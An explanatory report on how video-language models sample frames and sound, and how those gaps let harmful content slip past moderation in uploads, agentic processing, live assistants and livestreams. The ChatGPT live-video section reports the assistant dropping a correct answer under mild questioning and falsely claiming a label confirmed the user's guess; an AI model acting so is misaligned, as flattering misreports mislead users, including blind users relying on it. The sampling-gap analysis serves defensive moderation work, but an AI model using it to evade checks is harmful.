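Google's *Video understanding*, the developers' manual for its Gemini models, describes two ways of processing a video. The default is *static processing*, in which the software reads the video once at a fixed rate, normally one frame per second, regardless of the video's content. Developers can raise or lower the rate, and Google's example lowers it to one frame every two seconds. They can also set a start and end time, in which case the model receives nothing from the rest of the video.

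An image encoder, a neural network that represents pictures as numbers, turns each sampled frame into visual tokens. Gemini uses 66 tokens per frame at low resolution, the default for video, and 258 at high resolution. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* manual lists 70 and 280 for the Gemini 3 models.

Converting a frame to tokens compresses it heavily. A full high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so at 66 tokens per frame each token represents about 31,000 pixels, the area of a square 177 pixels wide. A small knife or a line of text may be visible in the sampled frame but be lost in this step. Google notes that higher resolution helps a model read fine text and identify small details, but uses more tokens and takes longer. Such a miss is a recognition error, but a better language model would not correct it if the encoder had already lost the detail.

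Gemini converts each second of the soundtrack into 32 tokens. These appear to cover the sound continuously, so they shouldn't miss a two-second spoken threat the way sampled frames can miss a two-second stabbing. But Gemini processes the sound as a single channel at only 1 kilobit per second, and Google Cloud warns that its models may make mistakes with sounds other than speech. The model may therefore have trouble recognising the screams and gunfire that a transcript leaves out.

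The software also adds a timestamp for every second of video, which gives the model information about the order of events. The model can also match a narrator's words to the pictures they accompany, at least to the nearest second or so.

Sampling remains the default because it uses fewer tokens than processing every frame. The table estimates token counts for a ten-minute video recorded at 30 frames per second, using Google's figures and excluding timestamps.

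| Setting | Sampled frames | Picture tokens | Sound tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second, low resolution | 600 | 39,600 | 19,200 | 58,800 |
| 1 frame per second, high resolution | 600 | 154,800 | 19,200 | 174,000 |
| 5 frames per second, low resolution | 3,000 | 198,000 | 19,200 | 217,200 |
| Every frame, low resolution | 18,000 | 1,188,000 | 19,200 | 1,207,200 |

Many Gemini models have a *context window*, the most they can take in at once, of one million tokens. At one frame per second, that is enough for about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. If the model received every frame, a ten-minute video would not fit.

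Google cautions that the default rate may miss details when a video has rapid motion or quick scene changes. It can also miss a very brief event entirely. By the coverage formula, half of all half-second segments would appear in none of the frames the model receives. Google Cloud advises customers to raise the rate for fast action or to slow the clip down.

Some models don't accept video files, so developers send them stills instead, often up to a fixed number. In the tests for *Moment-Video*, such models received one frame per second, up to 64 frames. For videos longer than about a minute, the software spread the 64 frames over the whole video, so a ten-minute upload would be reduced to about one frame every nine seconds.

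Finally, the model writes its answer, using the tokens from the video and the user's question. The answer may omit harmful content that reached the model. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found that five video-language models usually failed to mention harmful content that was plainly visible to people.

### When the model moderates and when it assists

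A platform can use a video-language model as a moderator by asking it whether a video breaks the rules and treating the answer as a verdict. The frames and sound that reach the model are the evidence for that verdict. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* describes this kind of moderation for the inputs and outputs of AI systems. Gemini classifies each item as safe or unsafe, and the customer's software can then block the unsafe ones. In an August 2025 version, Google recommended Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, because it was cheap and fast.

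The model can also be a user's assistant. When the user uploads a video and asks for a summary, the provider has to decide whether the model should answer. If a separate safety check makes that decision, it may not receive the same frames as the model.

For example, a check might sample one frame every five seconds while the assistant receives one every second, both starting from the first frame. A killing begins just after the six-second mark and lasts two seconds. The check clears the video because the frames at five and ten seconds show nothing wrong. The assistant then receives the frames at seven and eight seconds, which both show the killing.

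At these rates, the assistant always receives frames from a two-second harmful segment at a random position, but the check receives any only 40% of the time, so in 60% of cases only the assistant receives harmful frames. For a half-second segment, the assistant receives a harmful frame 50% of the time and the check 10%, so only the assistant receives one in 40% of cases. Conversely, a check that samples more densely than the assistant may block a video because of a frame that the assistant would never have received.

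Giving both systems the same frames would remove this mismatch, but both would then miss the same moments. For some purposes that is harmless, since a frame that never reaches the assistant can't directly affect its answer. But it matters when a parent asks whether a cartoon is suitable for a child, because the assistant would answer without receiving the worst half-second.

Two systems can also process the same frames differently. A checker that examines each frame separately would pass the four title cards that together threaten Sam, and the assistant would then receive all four at once. If the check covers only images, the assistant also receives an unscreened soundtrack.

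### What Google discloses about its filters

Google Cloud says that Gemini models refuse to answer questions about videos that violate its safety policies. It does not say whether a separate filter or the model itself decides this, or which frames the decision depends on.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters in more detail but does not explain how they treat video. One filter, which customers can't switch off, rejects prompts containing prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse material. Others score the model's responses for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, and customers set their thresholds. Google does not give a sampling rate for the prompt filter or state whether the filter scores frames separately or together.

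Filtering responses can't make up for a weak check on the video, because the response filter scores only what the model writes. If the model summarises the ten-minute market video as "a busy street market", the summary is harmless text, whether or not a frame of the stabbing reached the model.

Google Cloud's *responsible ai and usage guidelines* describes safety filters that screen the images and videos customers submit to Veo, which generates videos. The description does not include a sampling rate either.

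A developer reported blocked Gemini requests in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API*. According to one reply, the filter had judged part of the input, "often a single video frame", potentially unsafe. This would be consistent with the maximum rule, but the reply is troubleshooting advice to one developer, not official documentation, and it doesn't establish how the filter samples a video.

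### Whether current models use order and movement

Even if a model receives the right frames in the right order, it may not use that order. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 pairs of short videos. The two videos in a pair show nearly the same people, objects and background but differ in what happens over time. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second.

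Language models such as GPT-5 drafted two questions for each pair of videos, and human annotators reviewed them. The correct answer to each question was different for the two videos. The tested models received one frame per second of video. A model passed a pair only if it answered both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing would achieve about 6% of the time.

| | Single answers correct | Pairs passed |
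|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% |

The strict scoring makes the gap look larger than the share of correct single answers does. If Gemini's errors were independent, a model that got 76.2% of single answers right would pass only 0.762⁴, or 34%, of the pairs. But people scored almost perfectly by either measure, so the scoring doesn't account for the whole gap.

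Both leading models, Gemini and GPT-5, did worst on pairs that tested how a movement was carried out, such as its speed or force. Gemini passed 37% of these pairs and GPT-5 passed 32%. Moderators often depend on such differences, for instance to tell a playful push from an assault.

Shuffling GPT-5's input frames lowered its single-answer accuracy from 77% to 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-5 was therefore using the order of the frames, though not reliably.

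In other tests, shuffling the frames made little difference. *What Happens When* reports that two versions of an open model, LLaVA-OneVision, kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling slightly raised Qwen3-VL's score on one collection of emotion videos, from 0.551 to 0.554, and caused a small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

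One frame of a face often shows the emotion, so a model could ignore frame order when identifying emotions and still use it in another task, as GPT-5 did on the paired videos. The emotion study's result is therefore not "definitive evidence," as the study claims, that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* similarly cautions that a shuffle comparison tests whether frame order improves accuracy, not everything a model understands about time.

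*What Happens When* (2025) concludes that a high score on an ordinary video benchmark does not show that a model follows the order of events. *IsoVRBench* (2026) similarly tested nine models that score the quality of generated videos, and found that their rankings on five published benchmarks did not predict how sensitive they were to frame order. With only nine models, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

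*Moment-Video* helps to distinguish errors caused by missing frames from errors caused by poor use of the frames a model receives. It contains 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction. The researchers timed a sample of the events, and 88% lasted a second or less. People answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, got 40% of the full set right. The scoring was again strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it each time the options were reordered.

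Sampling more frames per second helped some models, but only up to a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at 16. Gemini 3 Pro followed a similar pattern on the paired videos, passing 56.2% at five frames per second and 49.7% at ten.

In *Moment-Video*, people also checked whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer 300 of the questions. At eight frames per second, the frames contained enough for at least 278 questions, depending on the model. The open models in this check still answered 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. Most of these errors therefore occurred because the model failed to use evidence it had received.

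Shuffling affected some questions far more than others. For one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell from 21% to 11% on counting questions but stayed at about 29% on questions about whether a brief event had happened. Counting repetitions requires following the sequence, while a single frame can show that something happened. If the same holds for harmful videos, a model may find a weapon in a shuffled video but fail to work out who attacked whom.

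None of these tests measures moderation, so their results don't show how often a model would miss harm in uploads. Most of the actions are harmless, and the paired videos average only eight and a half seconds. The results also predate Google's newest Flash models, which may do better. They are still a reason to test a model on order and movement before relying on it for either.

### Agentic processing

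In September 2026, Google launched *agentic processing*, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to inspect, at what frame rate, and whether to use images, sound or a transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) calls the model's role "goal-directed".

The model requests the parts of the file likely to be relevant to the user's question, and an internal tool loads them. The model then either requests more or writes its answer. In Google's example, a user asks for the three main arguments in a lecture. The model first inspects the transcript to find the main topics and then loads some frames to check the slides.

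This can overcome some limits of a fixed sampling rate. The model can find a promising stretch of video, then reload it at a higher rate and catch an event that lasts less than a second. Doshi and Lučić list catching such events among the intended uses, along with counting repeated movements and detecting anomalies.

Developers have to turn on agentic processing, and only some of Google's Flash models support it. Google suggests usually starting with it, especially for long videos. It recommends static processing for clips under five minutes that need a quick answer, and for tasks that need "frame-level precision across the entire clip". Moderation often needs that precision because a harmful segment can be anywhere in a video.

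Google advertises up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% better quality. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about online advertising, reported the underlying results, which compare static and agentic processing by Gemini 3.7 Flash on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tokens per question, static | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
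| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The 88% saving and the 7% gain come from different benchmarks. The saving is from the two tests on long videos, where accuracy rose by 1 and 3.5 percentage points. The 7% is a relative gain, equal to 5.3 percentage points, on Minerva, where the saving was smaller.

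Google ran these tests itself and compared the new mode with static processing at one frame per second and low resolution. PPC Land notes that Google cites no independent replication and publishes no cost table that would explain the 66%. Ponder, a company with early access, reported that the feature matched the recall of Ponder's own agentic system with about 3.5 times fewer input tokens. This is some outside support for the savings, but Ponder compared the feature with a system that already searched videos selectively.

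### Harm that the question does not ask about

All three benchmarks score models on their answers to questions. A model that skips 50 minutes of an hour-long video still succeeds if it answers correctly, but in a safety check, those 50 minutes would go unchecked for harm.

If the hour-long lecture contained a silent two-second clip of a killing and a student asked for the lecture's three main arguments, the model could answer correctly without loading any frame of the clip. The transcript would give no sign of the clip, and the slides the model needs would be elsewhere in the video. Static processing at one frame per second would sample the clip at least once, although the model might still not mention it.

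The benchmark figures give a rough idea of how much the model could leave out. At 66 tokens per frame, the 47,700 tokens that agentic processing used on 1H-VideoQA would cover about 720 frames, or one for every five seconds of an hour-long video. If the software spread those frames evenly, a two-second clip would have a 40% chance of containing one. The chance would probably be lower for a clip unrelated to the question, because the model also uses tokens on other material and concentrates its frames where it predicts the answer will be.

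This is an inference from how the feature works. Google has not published a test of how often agentic processing reaches harm that a question doesn't mention. The model might first scan the whole video quickly and detect the killing, and if it read the full transcript, its input would include any spoken threats in the lecture.

*Moment-Video* offers some indirect support for the concern. It compared 64 evenly spaced frames with sets of 64 frames chosen by two methods that use the question to help select them. The evenly spaced frames covered 582 of the 609 events that the researchers had timed. One method covered 567 and the other between 559 and 562, even though the questions were about those events. The differences are small and neither method is Google's, but choosing frames for relevance can clearly leave out relevant moments. The question would help such methods even less in finding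 harm unrelated to it.

A platform that uses the model as a moderator can ask about harm directly, for example whether any part of the video shows violence. The model then searches for harm, and it could do better than static processing because it can re-examine a stretch at a higher rate. But it does this only if its first look turns up signs of possible harm. If that look is sparse and the sound contains no such signs, the model may never load the two seconds that show the harm.

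For an assistant, agentic processing also makes it harder to match the safety check to the model's input. With static processing, the software can work out in advance which frames the model will receive and check those. It can't do this with agentic processing, because the selection depends on the question and on what the model finds along the way. The processing record may not show which frames were loaded either. In Google's published example, each load has an identification code but no start or end time.

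How much this matters will depend partly on how people use these assistants. Doshi and Lučić said that Google would bring agentic processing to the Gemini app and to Ask YouTube, which answers viewers' questions about the video they are watching. Viewers will mostly ask what the video explains or where to find something in it, and few will think to ask whether it also contains a killing.

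## Live camera assistants and live streams

Agentic processing lets a model reload any part of an uploaded file at a higher rate. In live video, the later frames do not exist yet. A *live camera assistant*, a model that receives microphone sound and camera images during a conversation, therefore has to answer from what has happened so far, as does software that checks a livestream while people watch it. A live check also has to reach a verdict quickly and cannot withdraw what people have already seen or heard.

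### Deciding before the video is over

Suppose a livestream shows a man holding a small child with both hands at the edge of a swimming pool. He may be about to push the child into deep water or pull the child back. If this were an uploaded recording, a check could examine the next frame before anyone else saw it. A live check that stops the stream at this point will also stop streams in which the man pulls the child to safety, but if it waits, viewers may see the child go under.

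A check on an uploaded video can use every frame, but a live check can use only the frames it has received so far. If a harmful stream and a harmless one have had identical pictures and sound up to a given moment, any checker that always gives the same output for the same input must give both the same verdict at that moment. A better model can use early clues, such as an angry voice, but without such clues it can prevent the harm only by stopping harmless streams too.

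A check that waits for the harm to begin lets viewers see some of it. Let D be the sampling interval and p the time the checker needs to judge a frame and stop the stream. As in the coverage formula, the wait for the next sampled frame can be anything from 0 to D. If the checker recognises the first harmful frame it receives, and the harm lasts long enough, the time that viewers spend watching it is:

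D/2 + p on average, and D + p at most

A system that samples one frame per second and has a perfect classifier would always catch a two-second stabbing. If it checked an upload before publication, nobody would see any of the stabbing. On a livestream, if each decision took half a second, viewers would see one second of it on average, and up to a second and a half, before the system cut the stream.

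A service can avoid this by broadcasting everything a little late. With a delay of at least D + p, here 1.5 seconds, the checker could stop the stream before viewers saw the stabbing. A concert audience might not notice the delay, but in a conversation it would come before every reply.

An assistant's spoken answers are also hard to withdraw. Google's developer manual *Send audio and video streams* describes a queue of speech that the app has received but not yet played. The app empties this queue when the user interrupts. A safety check could in principle empty the queue too, cutting off the rest of a harmful answer, though Google describes this only for interruptions. Emptying the queue could not take back words the user had already heard.

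### One image per second beside continuous sound

Developers use the Live API to build live assistants on Google's models. Google's *Gemini Live API overview* suggests uses such as shopping assistants, health companions, smart glasses and vehicles. In some of these uses, a user may rely on the assistant to notice danger.

The app sends the model sound and pictures separately. It samples the sound 16,000 times a second and streams it in small chunks, so no word or scream can fall between samples. It sends the pictures as still images, one per second. Developers can raise the frame rate for uploaded video, but Google's live manuals give only the one-per-second rate. Google warns that this rate makes the service unsuitable for tasks that involve fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports.

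A woman wearing smart glasses might ask her assistant to warn her of anything in her path. The glasses send one image at 0 seconds and the next at 1 second. An electric scooter swerves in front of her at 0.3 seconds and is gone by 0.8 seconds, so both images show an empty pavement. During that half-second, the microphone takes 8,000 measurements of the sound, but the camera sends nothing. The model would receive a shout from the rider, but no sign of a scooter that passed quietly.

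By the coverage formula, an image falls within a half-second event half the time. That would still not guarantee a useful warning. If the scooter appeared at 0.6 seconds and left at 1.1, the image at 1 second would show it, but the assistant would have only a tenth of a second to respond. Let d be the length of the hazard and p now the time from taking an image to starting the warning. For a warning to begin while the hazard is still there, an image has to fall at least p seconds before the hazard ends. The chance of this is:

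min(1, max(0, d − p)/D)

If a live camera assistant receives one image per second and takes half a second to respond, its chance of warning the user before a hazard ends is zero for a hazard lasting half a second, 50% for one lasting a second and 100% for one lasting a second and a half. These figures assume that the model recognises the hazard in the first image that shows it and speaks without being asked.

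Missing a hazard also matters more here than missing one harmful frame of an upload, because one recognised frame is enough to block the upload, while an assistant has to catch each hazard separately. If ten half-second hazards occur at unrelated moments during a walk, on average five of them will not appear in any image, and the chance that all ten appear is less than 0.1%.

The actual interval may be slightly longer than a second, because Google's sample program takes a picture, shrinks it and sends it before waiting one second. If those steps took a tenth of a second, the interval would be 1.1 seconds and the chance of sampling a half-second event would fall to 45%. The program also squeezes each picture to 768 by 768 pixels, Google's recommended size. A picture from a full high-definition camera would keep 71% of its height but only 40% of its width, which could make small lettering harder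 to read.

### What the model keeps during a long session

A live model can also lose evidence it did receive. It holds the conversation in a context window of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the size many Gemini models have for uploads. Unless the developer turns on compression, a session with sound and video ends after two minutes and a session with sound alone ends after 15 minutes, according to Google's *Start and manage live sessions*.

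Google attributes these limits to the number of tokens, but its published rates do not account for them. Sound uses 25 tokens per second and video uses 258, so together they would fill the context window in about seven and a half minutes. The window also holds text and the model's replies, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Compression lets a session continue indefinitely. When the number of tokens reaches a set level, the server discards the oldest turns of the conversation or replaces them with a summary. According to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, compression starts by default at 102,400 tokens, when the window is 80% full, and aims to keep half of them. At the published rates, the remaining 51,200 tokens cover about three minutes of sound and pictures. The true figure may be lower, since the two-minute limit suggests that sessions fill up faster than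 those rates imply.

Developers can choose to keep much less. Google warns that with a very low setting the model will rapidly "forget" older turns. One of Google's code samples keeps 2,000 tokens, enough for about seven seconds of sound and video, and another keeps 512, enough for less than two seconds. The values are examples of how to write the setting, not recommendations, but a developer who copied either sample unchanged would have an assistant with almost no visual memory.

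Discarding old frames matters most for combined-frame harm, such as when a video shows a shopkeeper and later shows the pistol and note that threaten them. If the scenes are ten minutes apart, the server may have discarded the shopkeeper's picture before the pistol appears. A summary of the earlier scene would help only if it mentioned the shopkeeper, but nothing about the shopkeeper suggested danger when the server wrote it.

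The same ten minutes would fit easily in the context window as an upload, and the model could compare the two pictures directly. In a live session, the developer's instructions stay in the window, so the model may still have an instruction to look for threats after it has lost the picture that would have revealed one.

### ChatGPT's live video with blind and visually impaired people

Live assistants could be especially useful to people who are blind or have low vision. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested the live video feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. They gave eight people, six blind and two with low vision, everyday tasks around a university building. Two researchers accompanied each participant for safety.

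The team designed nine tasks. Four involved examining objects, such as finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa or telling two spice bottles apart. In three others, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, the stairs or lift, and a sheltered bench outdoors. In the last two, they had to learn enough about a building's interior to discuss it with friends, and enough about their surroundings to tell a driver where to find them.

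ChatGPT did best when the picture was still and contained the answer. One participant held up three chocolate bars, and ChatGPT correctly named the one with 70% cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told another participant to tilt the bar away from the light and then read the label.

Its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one participant that there was a staircase behind her, but the researchers' recording showed none. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, then said that it had based this on how buildings are usually laid out. It also suggested that the umbrella was in a bed, but the room had no bed.

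ChatGPT also abandoned correct answers when mildly questioned. It correctly identified two spray bottles that one participant was holding as ruby grapefruit. When she asked, without trying to trick it, whether the scent was peppermint citrus, it agreed and wrongly claimed that the label said so. Another participant worried that the assistant's constant encouragement could be dangerous, because it might tell someone to keep going just as they were about to step off an edge.

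The failure most relevant to moderation was that ChatGPT stayed silent as the camera view changed. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle he was turning. It replied that it would, but said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One told ChatGPT that he doubted it would describe anything new unless he asked. It replied that it could describe what it saw as he moved the camera, but it gave one description and then said nothing while he panned around the room.

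Participants adapted by asking repeatedly. One asked eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella before she found it. For a hazard, relying on repeated questions would add a delay that a faster model could not remove. If a user asks for an update every ten seconds and the assistant speaks only when asked, a hazard that appears at a random moment will be present for an average of five seconds before the next question. If the hazard has gone by then, the answer may leave it out.

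Chang and colleagues did not measure how long ChatGPT took to reply, though one participant praised it for having "no delay or glitches" compared with human helpers on a video call. They also did not report how often ChatGPT sampled the camera, so it is unclear whether it stayed silent about the spice bottle because it received no clear frame or because nothing prompted it to speak. ChatGPT sent two participants back to places they had already searched. A short memory could explain this, but so could poor use of pictures still in the context window.

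The study had eight participants and did not count correct and incorrect answers, so it can show that these errors happen but not how often. It also tested a version that is now almost two years old, and newer models may do better. ChatGPT briefly displayed an on-screen warning against using the feature for navigation or safety decisions, but screen-reader users could not access the warning.

Google's Live API has since gained a preview feature called "proactive audio", which lets developers control when and in what contexts the model responds. Google's overview does not specify whether a change in the camera picture alone, such as a label coming into view, can make the model speak.

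The study tested assistance, not moderation, so none of its tasks involved harmful content. Its results still suggest that a live assistant would be difficult to use as a safety check, because a moderator needs a system that raises an alarm without being asked and gives the same verdict however a question is phrased.

### Published tests of a live model

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes a model that accepts sound, images, video and text, but all three benchmarks it reports use sound. One tests how well the model follows a long spoken conversation, and another tests how well it reasons about recordings. In the third, the model books travel from spoken requests.

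The card also lists automated tests, reviews by specialist staff and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model behave badly, but it gives no results from any of them. Its policies concern what the model produces, such as hate speech or instructions for causing harm. The card does not show how often the model recognises a weapon or an assault on camera, how quickly it responds, or how often it raises a false alarm.

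Google DeepMind published the card in March 2026, and Google's session manual already uses a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Live, in its examples. A company that wants to rely on either model for safety would have to test it on live images sent at one per second. A good score on uploaded videos would not be enough, because the model might have received more frames, a longer context and a direct question about harm in that test.

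### Runway's checks on generated live video

Runway, a company whose models generate video, has designed a system for live video that a model generates as the user watches. With Runway's older models, software checks the user's prompt and any uploaded pictures, the model generates the whole clip, and software checks the clip before the user sees it. Runway's forthcoming real-time models will show the video while generating it, so the user will have watched it before a check on the finished clip can run.

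McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes Runway's solution, which checks the video at three points:

1. Software screens the user's input. This has to be faster than before, because the user expects the video to start almost at once.
2. While the video plays, Runway sends frames to a separate moderation model and halts the stream if the model finds a problem.
3. Before the user can download or share the clip, Runway checks it again as a whole.

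McDowell explains that the final check is meant to catch harm that appears only in the context of the full video. The user has already seen the clip by then, so the check protects only people who might receive it later. This is a reasonable compromise for generated video, because only the person who requested the clip watches it during streaming. But a public livestream may have thousands of viewers before any final check.

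Runway chose its moderation model, CoPE-B from the company Zentropi, for its speed. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each step of a calculation, which makes it about as fast as a model with four billion. A review takes less than half a second on average.

McDowell says in one place that a user might see prohibited material for less than a second, and in another for less than half a second. The exposure time depends on how many frames Runway sends per second, which the company has not published. The table applies the exposure formula, assuming that every review takes exactly half a second and that the model recognises the first harmful frame.

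| Frames sent per second | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s | 1.50 s |
| 2 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s |
| 10 | 0.55 s | 0.60 s |
| 24 | 0.52 s | 0.54 s |

To keep exposure below one second, Runway would need to send more than two frames per second. To keep exposure below half a second, it would need to send frames frequently and review them in clearly less than half a second. Some reviews could take longer than half a second even if the average review time was shorter. A user would see prohibited material for longer when a review was slow or the model failed to recognise the first harmful frame.

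In Runway's own tests, the input check blocked the worst content. Borderline prompts sometimes got through and produced a brief glimpse of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. The company has not published a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't compare the three checks. Its description also covers only frames, so it is unclear what would happen if a real-time model generated harmful sound.

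### A TikTok livestream that stayed up after software flagged it

A fast moderation verdict does not help if the platform is slow to act on it. On 4 August 2026, the American celebrity blogger Perez Hilton appeared to harm himself during a TikTok livestream. Viewers called emergency services, and he was taken to hospital alive. The stream stayed online for about 15 minutes and drew thousands of reports, according to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*.

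TikTok told reporters that its software had flagged Perez Hilton's livestream within minutes. Ray (2026) reported in *TikTok Explains Delay in Removing Perez Hilton’s Self-Harm Livestream* that the stream then went to the company's American moderation team. A spokesperson blamed a "moderator error" for the delay in removing it, according to Fox Business' *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream* (2026).

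LBC reported that TikTok gave Vanity Fair a somewhat different account, in which the moderator tried to remove the stream and received an "error" message. That could mean TikTok's own tools failed, whereas the first account points to a person's mistake. Both accounts come from TikTok, and no independent investigation has confirmed either.

If TikTok's account is right, the software detected the harm and most of the delay came after the flag, so this was not a sampling miss. Sampling more often would have made almost no difference, since going from one frame per second to two would shorten the longest wait for a sampled frame by half a second in a stream that lasted about 15 minutes.

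Hilton's account started several more livestreams, and TikTok removed them within 90 seconds and banned the account, Fox Business reported. This shows the company could act much faster, although its staff may already have been watching the account. TikTok could also let software cut off a stream without waiting for a person. That would have avoided the error in this case, but every false alarm would interrupt a harmless broadcast, possibly when someone needed viewers to call for help.

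Ending the stream did not remove the recordings that viewers had made. Three weeks later, LBC found hundreds of copies still circulating on TikTok. To catch them, TikTok would have to match them to the original or recognise the harm again. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator who is taking legal action against the company, reported one copy on 19 August. An hour later, TikTok replied that it had reviewed the video and found no violation.

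## What each remedy fixes and what it costs

A platform that finds harmful videos slipping past its checks will often start by sampling more frames. It can usually do this by changing one setting, without buying or training a new model. The argument that denser sampling is enough has four premises:

1. Every harmful video contains at least one frame that is harmful by itself.
2. Denser sampling will reach that frame.
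3. The checker will recognise the harm in it.
4. The extra cost and false alarms are acceptable.

### Whether denser sampling is enough

Some harmful videos contain no harmful frame. The threat to Sam is clear only when the title cards are read together, a still from a dangerous flashing sequence shows only red or blue, and a sleeping cat looks harmless whatever the voice on the soundtrack says. A supporter of denser sampling could answer that such videos are rare, and that one still is enough to identify most nudity, gore and extremist symbols.

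This argument may be right for what viewers see, because the studies of harm that depends on several frames together or on their order used generated or specially selected videos, so they can't show how common such uploads are. When *The Temporal Moderation Gap* scored every frame of clips that had passed a sampled check, it caught only about a third of them, but the clips came from descriptions of harm that tends not to show in single frames. The argument is less convincing for sound, since Purohit and colleagues counted over 5.9 million Reels with songs that broke Meta's rules. So it works, at best, for harm that a person could recognise in a single still.

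Denser sampling does capture frames that show that kind of harm. By the coverage formula, at least one sampled frame always falls in the harmful segment if the sampling interval is no longer than the segment. A platform can also check every frame. Some services cap the number of frames or the length of the video, but a platform can change the cap or choose another service.

Sampling more frames also gives the checker more chances to recognise the harm, and some frames will show it more clearly, as when an attacker turns and the knife comes into view. But a checker often repeats its mistakes on similar frames. In the streaming experiment by Cao and colleagues, checking 16 times as many frames cut the number of harmful frames that reached viewers by only a third.

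Newer models have trouble with recognition too. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested models that screen text, pictures, sound and video. The best model caught 65% of unsafe inputs that were video alone and 79% of those that combined video with text. Sampling may have caused some of these misses, but the result gives platforms little reason to assume that a model will recognise harm in whatever it receives.

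### False alarms across many frames

Let q be the chance that a checker wrongly scores a harmless frame above the threshold. If its errors on n frames are independent, it makes no mistake on any of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The maximum rule therefore flags the harmless video with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Checking more frames flags more harmless videos by mistake. If a checker has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame and samples one frame per second, it checks 60 frames of a one-minute video and flags about 6% of harmless videos. If it checks all 1,800 frames, it flags about 83%. On a platform with 100,000 harmless one-minute uploads a day, false alarms would rise from about 5,800 to 83,500. At a minute each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,400 hours a day instead of 97.

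The true increase is smaller because errors come in runs. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a checker that mistakes one frame of a beach scene for nudity will probably make the same mistake on the next. The table compares independent errors with runs of 10 frames (a third of a second) and 30 frames (one second), with an average of 0.1% of harmless frames wrongly flagged in each case.

| Frames checked in a one-minute video | Independent errors | Runs of 10 frames | Runs of 30 frames |
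|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 300 | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,800 | 83% | 16% | 6% |

Sampling more frames makes it more likely to catch a run of harmless frames that the classifier wrongly flags, just as it makes it more likely to catch a harmful segment. Once the interval between sampled frames is no longer than the run, sampling always catches the run, so more frames add no more false alarms. These runs vary in length in real videos, so a platform has to measure how sampling more frames affects false alarms on its own videos.

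A platform that adds frames should also reset its threshold, because extra frames can raise a video's maximum score but never lower it. It can run the new check on a large set of harmless videos, record each video's highest score, and choose a threshold that only an acceptable share of them exceed. With 2,000 videos and a target of 5%, random variation would usually change the measured share by no more than about one percentage point. The 30 clips in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* were far too few to set a threshold this way.

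The higher threshold then lowers recall, so the platform can catch more brief harm but less prolonged harm. Suppose a platform moves from one frame every five seconds to one per second, and the new threshold lowers the checker's recall from 80% to 60% of harmful frames. Its chance of flagging a two-second stabbing still rises, from 32% to at least 60%. But the old setting already took six frames from a 30-second beating. If the checker flags either all of the beating's frames or none, the extra frames don't help, and its chance of flagging the beating falls from 80% to 60%.

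With dense sampling, a system can also require several neighbouring frames to exceed the threshold before it flags a video. At 30 frames per second, half a second of gore fills 15 frames, so requiring three in a row would remove isolated false positives without losing the gore. The system would still flag false positives that last ten frames, and it would miss harm that lasts only one or two.

### Taking a frame from every shot

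Software can also choose frames better instead of sampling more of them. In *scene-change sampling*, it compares neighbouring frames to find the cuts, then takes at least one frame from every shot, as Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding does. Even a half-second clip edited into a cartoon then gets at least one frame.

Taking one frame from each shot works only when the harm has its own shot. If a stabbing takes up two seconds of an unbroken one-minute shot, a single frame from that shot has about a 3% chance of showing it, compared with 40% for sampling one frame every five seconds. A platform can reduce this risk by also limiting the time between frames.

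Scene-change sampling requires the software to decode the whole video, and the amount of processing is less predictable because videos with more cuts produce more frames to check. A checker that examines each frame separately would still pass the four title cards, but the method would help a model that processes frames together, because it would supply a frame from each card.

### SafeWatch

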